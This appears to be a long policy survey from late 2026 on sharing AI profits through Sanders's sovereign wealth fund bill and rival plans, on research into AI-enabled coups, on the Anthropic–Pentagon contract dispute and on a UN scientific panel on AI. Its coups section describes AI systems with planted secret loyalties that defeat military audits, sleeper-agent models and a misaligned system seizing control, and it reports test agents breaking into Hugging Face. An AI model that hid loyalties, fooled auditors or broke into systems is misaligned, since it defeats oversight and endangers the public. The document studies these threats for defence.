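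In May, Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2026) summarised the article for readers of The Hill, a Washington newspaper, in *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence*. At the start of June, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill in the New York Times and cited the article as a basis for it, as TaxProf Blog noted in *Bearer-Friend and Polcz on Taxing Ai* (2026). He introduced the bill on 18 June. This fits Kingdon's advice to have a solution ready before the policy window opens, although the solution came from tax lawyers and not AI governance researchers.

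### Sanders's bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. It counts four kinds of business: AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and AI models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off its AI business, and the tax would apply only to that part. Sanders's summary gives companies 90 days to do this. Customers who buy more than $25 million of AI products would have to report the purchase, which would help the tax authorities find companies that claimed to be under the threshold.

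Each company would issue enough shares to give the Treasury half of the total, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. The Treasury would receive every class of share in proportion, including the shares with extra votes that let some founders control their companies. If the company later issued more shares, to employees for instance, it would have to issue matching shares to the fund.

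*An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, points out that the Act would override company bylaws that require the board or shareholders to approve new shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz welcomed the bill, even though half is far more than they had in mind.

A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the shares and choose directors for each company. With half the votes, it would have just enough to defeat an ordinary resolution but not to pass one alone, which matches Sanders's stated aim of letting the public say no. The Commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

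The President would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Both leaders normally come from the party that controls their chamber, and they would only have to consult senior members of the minority party, and only on five of the seven seats, though Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The firmer protection is a rule that no more than four commissioners may belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

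### The $1,000 payment

Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 each for about 342 million people.

The source of the cash is much less clear. Sanders told reporters that it would come from company dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would own half of each company, so to give it $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, nearly six times what Alphabet earned before tax in 2024.

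In a critical blog post, *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) calculates that a 5% payout is about ten times the usual cash yield of technology shares. At a yield of 0.5%, the fund would collect $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. It might borrow the rest of the payout against its shares, but the public would then have to repay part of its dividend.

The $7 trillion estimate also predates any such law. Investors would probably pay less for companies whose largest shareholder wanted the power to slow them down. If share prices fell by 30%, the payment would fall by 30% too, to about $715. Sanders's office says that companies would bear the losses if values dropped. Taxpayers would not lose money, since they would have put none in, but their dividend would shrink.

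The Act would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing, so it would not guarantee anyone a cheque. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

### What Trump and the companies offered

In April 2026, before Sanders made his proposal, OpenAI published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. The paper partly revived Altman's earlier fund. Altman met Sanders in June and agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not with half. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that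 Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a national fund. Cameron mentions a later Washington Sun report that Altman had privately denied any such plan.

If every company covered by the Act gave 5%, the fund would hold about $700 billion at the same prices. The 5% payout rule would then give each American roughly $100 a year, and actual dividends would probably cover about a tenth of that.

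Trump told reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, making the public a partner. According to a count Cameron cites, his administration already owns shares in as many as thirty companies, including the chip maker Intel and US Steel. Most of these stakes come from deals with individual companies, often in return for public money, so the President can obtain them without a new tax. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*.

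In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz reject voluntary deals in which AI companies give the government shares. They expect the companies to want something in return, most likely lighter regulation, and they call the arrangement a form of corruption. The shares might carry no votes, and a later administration could quietly undo the deal. They also argue that companies should prefer a law, because a President who negotiates case by case can turn against them. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model at short notice. Their warning about what companies want in return is plausible, but Sanders's Act would have to pass Congress, which the same companies can lobby.

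Anthropic's plan relies mainly on public spending and ties it to the unemployment rate. The Windfall Trust summarises it in *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*:

- With unemployment near 5%, about its present level, the government would open investment accounts holding some AI shares for children, young adults and workers in exposed jobs. It would also offer wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job.
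- At around 10%, unemployment benefits would last longer and start automatically.
- Above any historical peak, payments would move towards a universal basic income, with new taxes on consumption, capital gains and the use of AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a June essay that rapid growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he expected many people to need long-term income support, and taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains could fund it. The Windfall Trust objects that unemployment is a late signal, because people who never get a first job or who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Larger payments tied to unemployment might therefore start well after the damage. The Trust also noted that Anthropic had not promised to share its own equity. Anthropic did so in October, but it put the shares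 in a fund it owns, so the government has no stake.

### Objections to a public stake

An AI fund pays off only if AI companies keep the gains from AI. The Windfall Trust asks what would happen if those gains went instead to their suppliers, to businesses that use AI, or to consumers through lower prices. The Act partly addresses this by taxing makers of AI chips and owners of data centres as well as the companies that build models. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had suggested a similar tax on any supplier that earns a large share of its revenue from AI companies. But neither version would tax a bank that used AI to halve its staff and kept the savings.

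The Trust's remedy is to hold a wider range of shares, as Norway's oil fund does by spreading oil money over thousands of companies around the world (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Norway's fund owns more than $390,000 of assets per Norwegian, compared with about $20,000 per American in Sanders's plan. Sanders's fund could not diversify like this because it could not sell its AI shares to buy others. If consumers received most of the gain, there would be less need for a fund, although cheap software would not replace a lost salary.

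A government that owns AI companies may want to protect them, because any rule that cut their profits would also cut the public's dividend. A stake in OpenAI but not in its competitors would give officials a reason to favour OpenAI. Zuckerman suspects that this is part of the appeal for companies that worry about regulation and Chinese competition. The Act limits favouritism among large companies reasonably well by taking the same share of each. It also bars the Commission from coordinating competitors and forbids using the fund for bailouts. It offers less protection to start-ups trying to displace companies the state already half owns, and it would not stop members of Congress from considering the dividend when voting on a safety law.

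Cameron also argues that the public can have money or control but not both for long, because shares produce serious money only when they are sold, and selling them gives up votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a 50% stake is large enough to sell a little at a time. But a fund that sold 5% of its remaining shares every year would own only about 30% of each company after ten years. That would still be a powerful position, but Roll Call reports that the Act would not let the fund sell at all.

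Investors might also leave, because once a government has taken half of a company, they have reason to fear that it will do so again. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI and could delay some development, but consider this a smaller harm than those AI is already causing. No one knows how large the effect would be at 50%, because no country has tried anything close to that with a successful industry of this size.

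### The Windfall Trust and the state of the plans

The Windfall Trust is the closest this subject has to an institutional home. It aims to ensure that the economic benefits of advanced AI go to many people rather than a few companies. *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents the Trust's main reference work, an organised collection of policies for an economy changed by AI. These range from near-term help for workers who lose their jobs to arrangements for a world in which human labour has lost much of its value. At its launch, the Trust wrote that relatively few policymakers were seriously working on the economics of AI and that even fewer were developing specific responses. Funding for such work has since grown, including a $250 million commitment from the OpenAI Foundation.

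The atlas makes it easier for officials to find ideas, but the Trust does not campaign for any one of them. It did not write Sanders's bill, and it often uses its newsletter to criticize plans that politicians adopt. In December 2026 the main plans stood as follows.

| Plan | What companies would give | Public control over companies | Stage of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's Act | Half their shares, once | Votes and board seats | Third: full legal text |
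| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Reportedly 5% of their shares | None proposed in detail | Second: staff, no known legal text |
| Trump's stakes | Whatever each company agrees to | Depends on the deal | Second: officials assigned, no fund |
| Anthropic's tiers | Nothing at first; AI taxes if unemployment is extreme | None | Second: staff, no known legal text |

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) has the most complete text but poor prospects. BillTrack50 lists Sanders as the only sponsor and records no step after the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Polcz and Bearer-Friend wrote in August 2026, in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". That may be true of the general idea, but it has not produced votes for this bill, which will lapse when the current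 Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Part of a later version might be eligible for budget reconciliation, which, as Faivre and Cen point out, lets Congress pass tax measures by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Reconciliation excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, so the share tax might qualify, but the board seats and forced break-ups probably would not.

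In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to design a national wealth fund, but Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reported that none existed by June 2026. He said "I might" when TIME asked him in October about taking shares in AI companies.

States have gone further with narrower taxes. Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Such a tax is easy to assess because utilities already meter the power, but it does not give the public a share of AI profits.

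### People outside the United States

All of the American plans would pay Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. The argument for Sanders's bill is that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge and "must benefit humanity", but the bill's payments would go only to people in the United States. Foreign shareholders would also help pay for them, because the new shares would dilute their stakes. A counterargument is that Congress answers to American voters and other governments are free to tax AI themselves.

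*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) separates countries that own AI companies from countries that buy AI from abroad, which would find AI wealth difficult to tax. The United States can tax the owners' wealth and dividends because they live there. If a British company replaces its staff with an American AI service, the fee is a business cost that reduces the company's taxable profit in Britain, and the provider makes its profit elsewhere. Britain cannot impose a wealth tax on American shareholders either. The paper recommends a levy at source, a tax that Britain would collect on the payment before it left the country. The provider could avoid an American tax by moving its headquarters, but the levy would still apply to payments from its British customers.

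A source levy would help countries that buy a lot of AI. A poor country whose businesses buy little would collect little, even if AI elsewhere had destroyed the export industries it depended on. Helping such countries would require payments across borders, which O'Keefe and colleagues wanted their distributor to make.

International sharing has therefore stayed at the first stage of uptake, with research but no government sponsor. The closest official text is the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a voluntary pledge for members of the G20 group of large economies, issued at a meeting in North Carolina in September. Countries that support it promise to train workers and widen hiring at home, but not to send money abroad. The Windfall Trust intends to help national groups write plans for their own countries, and no organisation is known to be drafting an agreement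 to share AI profits across borders.

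## Why did research on AI-enabled power grabs have so few sponsors before 2025?

A country could share the profits of AI fairly and still lose its government to a small group that controlled the technology. Dafoe's 2018 agenda named lasting totalitarianism as one of four ways AI could lead to catastrophe. A detailed account of how a few people might use AI to seize a state came only in April 2025, in *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It was published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI.

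### Why plotters have needed other people

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. Forethought's explanation is that a plotter has to persuade soldiers, and soldiers in a democracy usually support its institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Rulers already in office also depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike.

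Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could end coup leaders' dependence on other people once it outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and can control robots that replace soldiers. No AI system could do all of this when they wrote, but they noted that many researchers and executives thought such a system plausible within five or ten years. They identify three things that would then make a coup easier: AI systems loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to powerful AI.

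*Singular loyalty* means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader. A president, as commander-in-chief, could demand that military robots follow presidential orders. If the developers trained the robots to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order.

*Secret loyalty* means that an AI system appears to serve its users while working for somebody else, as a spy does.

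*Exclusive access* means that a few people control abilities nobody else has. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human worker. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI will by then need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, which is far from certain.

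### A coup through secret loyalty

One of the paths that Forethought describes starts inside an AI company.

1. The company automates its own research. Managers replace most of the engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management decides that these would slow the work down.
2. The chief executive tells the systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Planting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal, so a rule to obey the law might not prevent it, and few people are left in the laboratory to notice.
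3. Each generation of AI builds the next one and passes the loyalty on.
4. The armed forces buy drones, robots and communication systems that these AI systems designed or now operate. Military testers look for hidden loyalties, but the company's AI is better than theirs, and its systems put great effort into passing the tests.
5. On the executive's order, the weapons seize the capital.

Someone plotting a coup would not need the whole army. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, notes in its guide *Extreme power concentration* that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win when everyone else believes resistance is pointless. Forethought suggests that someone who controlled an AI adviser used throughout the army could have it tell every officer at once that the coup had already succeeded.

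Researchers have shown a weak version of step 2 by training "sleeper agent" models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But the deception in today's models is crude and easy to find, and planting it takes so much technical work that an executive would struggle to do it unnoticed. Nobody has shown that a planted loyalty could survive several generations of models and a serious military inspection.

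Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but does not put a probability on it. The risk may look too small to worry about because it requires five steps, which would all happen about once in 240 tries if each had an independent one-in-three chance. But the steps are not independent, because a large technical lead would help the executive hide the loyalty, defeat the auditors and become the military's main supplier. If there were a one-in-three chance of such a lead, and each of the other four steps then had a 70% chance, the total would be about 8%. These numbers are invented and leave out the chance that the executive would want to seize power at all, but the example illustrates how much the risk depends on whether one AI project gets far ahead of the rest.

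The table compares this path with the others.

| Path | What the plotter would need | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient weapons | Military AI that puts one leader's orders above the law | Split command among many officers, or require several approvals |
| Secretly loyal weapons | Hidden control of the AI that designs or runs them | Audits, and several independent AI suppliers |
| Hacking | Much better cyber abilities than the defenders, and weapons with shared flaws | Use the best AI to repair critical systems first |
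| Secret arms build-up | Near-monopoly on AI that can design weapons, plus automated factories | Government oversight of weapons research and convertible factories |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | Superior AI for strategy, propaganda and surveillance | Wide access to the same tools, and a ban on partisan use of government AI |

### The proposed safeguards

Several of the safeguards are rules for how AI systems should behave. A company can write them into its model specification, the document that sets out this behavior and guides training. Forethought wants AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or plant a secret loyalty. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, has since led the main paper on training AI agents to follow the law.

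Someone has to interpret such rules, and the interpreter gains power. If AI systems followed the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers could have secret intentions. If the systems deferred to a committee, much as people defer to courts, the committee could stage a coup. If they relied on their own reading of the text, somebody might exploit a loophole. Forethought leaves the question open, but recommends putting a great deal of effort into finding cases where the rules fail, even absurd ones, and testing models against them.

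Companies would also have to check for hidden loyalties. In an alignment audit, investigators examine whether a model has objectives that its developers have not disclosed. They would need access to the model's inner workings and training data, and ideally to the history of changes to the training code. Forethought also suggests that separate teams handle different stages of development and that several people review all the code. The company could record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from its contents, so that anyone could detect later tampering, though not a loyalty planted before the model was finished.

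The remaining safeguards give more people knowledge of the most advanced AI and influence over it. Some abilities should be shared more widely than others. AI that designs weapons should not spread widely, but several government bodies should oversee its development and use, including any weapons research that private companies do with it. Companies should give hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and most planning and strategy tools should be available to the public. Forethought also advises governments against merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks require it, because nobody outside such a project would have the skill to audit it.

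A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may also be strong enough to remove the safeguards against one. Forethought gives several reasons why safeguards could still help. Many people might seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared, so preventing that opportunity is worthwhile. Safeguards that impose little burden are hard to justify removing. Removing some safeguards also requires another party's consent, since a government cannot rewrite an AI company's contract terms alone. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War tested that last claim in 2026.

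### Earlier work and who paid for it

Before 2025, researchers had studied most aspects of AI-enabled power grabs separately. Forethought cites political science books on coups without AI, such as Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) and Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). Computer scientists had studied hidden behaviour in machine learning models. People worried about the very long term had asked whether AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examined that question, and 80,000 Hours had a separate guide to stable totalitarianism.

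The coups report had a sponsor before 2025, as Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working for Open Philanthropy, which had also supported the Windfall Clause. The Future of Life Institute's early grant paid for work under Dafoe, whose agenda covered tyranny among many other topics. So some money was available, but it went to individual researchers or broad programmes, and neither arrangement gave anyone the job of getting safeguards adopted.

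### Possible reasons for the neglect

People who work on the subject have said little about why so few others do. 80,000 Hours comes closest to an explanation, saying that the field is so young that nobody knows what works and that badly executed plans could backfire. It therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, which also keeps the field small. Forethought adds that, in a crisis, officials may find it easy to dismiss the danger as speculative. Neither blames donors' conflicts of interest, partisan politics or a shortage of experts, so those explanations are inferences from circumstances.

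The best-supported inference is that attention went to other dangers. 80,000 Hours ranks takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem, and GovAI's 2025 workstreams did not include power grabs. It is also natural to put off asking whom an AI system should obey until someone can make it obey. Forethought argues against waiting, because a plotter might use an AI system without realising that it had goals of its own, stage a successful coup with it, and then lose power to the system.

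Concern about terrorists and foreign spies may also have drawn attention away from power grabs, because the usual remedies for those threats can make a power grab easier. Restricting access to a dangerous model keeps it from terrorists but gives the few people who still have it a larger advantage over everyone else. A researcher who had spent years arguing for tighter control would have had to consider whether the people in control might misuse the model.

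Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. AI companies and governments also employ many governance researchers and fund some of their work, so these institutions had a reason to prefer other subjects. The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. The work did come from a private foundation with no army or AI company, which fits the explanation, but most unusual AI research also got its money from private foundations. Forethought thanks Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, for comments on its report, so well-connected people in the field were willing to help.

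Fear of seeming partisan plausibly deterred sponsors. A warning that a president could use loyal AI to escape the law sounds like an attack on whoever is president, and American charities may not campaign for or against candidates. 80,000 Hours recommends saying "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", which it considers more adversarial, but its concern is provoking powerful people in general. The topic also fits poorly with what Carpenter's gatekeepers look for in a cause, because its perpetrators are either hypothetical or in office and its victims are nearly everyone.

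A lack of expertise explains less of the shortage of sponsors. Someone writing about AI coups needs to know about military command, constitutional law and how companies train models, and few people know all three. But there were scholars to consult, and De Bruin and Taeko Hiroi, another political scientist who studies coups, both commented on Forethought's draft. Nobody had the time to bring the fields together until Open Philanthropy paid salaries for that work.

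Funders and officials also lacked an agreed threat model, meaning an account of who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where someone could stop them. Researchers can give officials an estimate of expected deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism, but they had no comparable estimate for coups and still don't. More work followed quickly after Forethought published its paths to a coup in April 2025, which suggests that the missing threat model was an obstacle. But Donald Trump had begun his second term that January, and AI was improving fast, either of which could also explain the new interest.

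### Growth after April 2025

By September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration, fewer of them full time. The only public grant round it knew of was worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours guide that gives these figures and also co-wrote the coups report, so the figures are not an independent check on Forethought's influence. Forethought also runs the form that readers can use to volunteer.

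The guide defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. AI could bring this about through wealth or control of information as well as through force, as in a coup. If governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies rather than workers, they would have less reason to look after their citizens. People might also come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies that built them.

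*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 paper by the policy researchers Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, sets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip sales in early 2026 could give the company the means to meet the first condition, but it does not meet the other two. A coup in one small country would be a power grab, but it would not disempower most of the world's people. The definition makes it easier to decide which cases count, though an official would still have to judge when power has become impossible to contest.

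OpenAI's 2018 charter had already committed it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", without specifying who would check. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's reasoning, which is close to Forethought's, is that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, so AI systems that replace those people should be able to refuse as well. The constitution covers Anthropic's generally available models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

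### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The contract barred the department from using Anthropic's technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. ASIS's *Legal Report*, written for security professionals, dates the contract to 2024 and its renewal to 2025.

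In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion for its account of what happened next. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

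Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, according to the technology news site Built In, and Trump ordered the federal government to stop using its products. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

Anthropic justified its two limits by saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It did not present them as protection against a coup. In a public statement, it accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and said that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. Still, Forethought's account of how a leader could escape control includes both weapons that need no soldiers and surveillance that needs few officials. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot".

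Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority considered it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

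Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. Someone worried about power grabs could share that fear, because Forethought lists AI executives among the people most likely to attempt one, and a company that can switch off a country's military AI has a power no voter gave it. The same person could also worry about a government that wants AI without outside limits. "Any lawful use" would reassure few people in a constitutional crisis, when the dispute is about what the law permits.

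The case weakens Forethought's argument that contract terms are hard to remove. The department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company for insisting on them and buy from another supplier. Forethought's advice to use several suppliers makes this easier, because the government can then drop the one with the strictest terms. A statute would bind every supplier and the department. Forethought accepts that laws are harder to pass than company rules, and harder to undo.

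On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, since it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision was known by early December.

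### Arguments against making this a priority

Power may remain dispersed without any special effort. AI's abilities in areas such as persuasion may level off at a modest level, or AI research may speed up too little for one company to pull far ahead. Altman cited the number of strong competitors as a reason for dropping OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. 80,000 Hours points out that a country would probably need more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else combined, and that no country has more than a quarter. People who hold power today, including voters, would fight to keep it.

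80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power far from certain but likely enough to justify work on it. Competition between companies makes secret loyalties easier to detect, because rivals' systems can check each other, but it would not stop a president from demanding obedient robots from every supplier.

Research on AI-enabled power grabs could make the problem worse. Publishing detailed paths to a coup might give somebody the idea, and leaders who believe their rivals are planning to seize power might try to do it first. A government could also use the danger as a reason to put its allies in charge of AI companies. 80,000 Hours suggests concentrating on work that a plotter would find hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, instead of detailed scenarios. The coups report was risky by that standard because its scenarios are quite specific. But they describe what a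 plotter would need without explaining how to build it, and officials would struggle to guard against a path that nobody had described.

Some safeguards against power grabs may also increase other dangers from AI. Sharing powerful models more widely could help terrorists, and keeping several AI projects in competition could push each to neglect safety. Someone who thinks that takeover by a misaligned AI would be ten times as bad as takeover by a human group should reject a safeguard that cuts the chance of a human takeover by ten percentage points but raises the chance of an AI takeover by more than one. On this view, a human takeover that ended the race might be the lesser evil.

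A person who seized power with AI would have to trust the AI system with weapons and could not ask many other people to monitor it, so the attempt would give a misaligned system its best chance to take control. Whether preventing power grabs conflicts with preventing AI takeover depends on the safeguard. Audits for hidden objectives guard against both, because they could reveal a loyalty whether a chief executive planted it or it arose by accident in training. Wider access and opposition to a single national project do involve a trade-off, and 80,000 Hours does not claim to know whether their benefits outweigh their risks.

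### How far the proposals had got by December 2026

The research has passed the first two stages of uptake. Open Philanthropy has funded it, Longview Philanthropy has issued a call for proposals, and Forethought and a few other groups have staff who work on it. Uptake of the individual safeguards varies widely.

| Safeguard | Furthest stage reached | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems refuse to help seize power | Fourth: a company adopted it | In Anthropic's constitution, with no known law requiring it |
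| Contract limits on government use | Fifth: a contract bound the Pentagon | The Pentagon rejected the limits, and the case continues |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Second: researchers work on methods | No known legal requirement |
| Divided control of military AI | First: published principles | No known draft rule |
| Protections for a single national AI project | First: published principles | No known draft rule |

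The contract limits got furthest and then lost ground, at least for Anthropic. Rules on the command of military AI face the hardest route, because the natural institution to adopt them is the Department of War, which has spent much of 2026 in court defending its right to drop a supplier that insisted on limits. Congress could impose such rules by statute, though the statute would still need to be drafted.

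## What became of the plans for new international AI institutions?

An act of Congress could bind the Pentagon and American AI companies, but it would have little force over developers elsewhere. In spring 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI systems, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

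Other people wanted an AI version of the UN's climate panel or of CERN, the European physics laboratory. These comparisons can confuse, because one organisation may do several jobs. The IAEA, for example, also helps countries use nuclear technology. Asking what a new body would do is clearer. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions and the obstacles each would face. Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, was a co-author of the second paper.

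Most of the proposals call for one or more of five functions: agreeing on the science, setting standards, inspecting, doing joint research, and sharing access to the technology. A sixth, responding to emergencies, overlaps with the crisis hotline.

### Agreeing on the science

Ho and colleagues described a Commission on Frontier AI that would gather experts to assess the capabilities and potential dangers of advanced AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. The commission would need good experts and enough independence from the governments that appointed them, but almost no legal power.

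Ho and colleagues doubted that a panel on AI could reach a real consensus, partly because there was little research to assess. The latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Maas and Villalobos cite a critic who adds that the IPCC followed nearly two decades of international climate assessments. Companies also hold much of the data that a panel on AI would use.

France and Canada proposed a panel on the IPCC model in 2018, but it became a looser body, the Global Partnership on AI. The United Nations succeeded in August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can publish shorter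 briefs in between.

The panel has a mandate but no budget of its own. The resolution tells the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invites governments, companies and foundations to donate, provided they do so publicly. UN agencies that already work on AI provide administrative support. The Assembly appointed the members from more than 2,600 candidates by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

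Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

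The panel has worked quickly so far, writing a preliminary report in three months, in time for a UN meeting in July 2026. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the incident, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The title refers to the brief's main finding, that an AI system had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. The panel concluded that halting this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

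An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel's briefs come out faster, but Oweke points out that they go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Still, the panel has answered the objection that the field was too young for such a body, because it could produce a useful assessment of a single incident without settling the larger dispute about AI's future. One of its two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote the 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues, so at least one person carried the idea from research into an institution.

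### Setting standards

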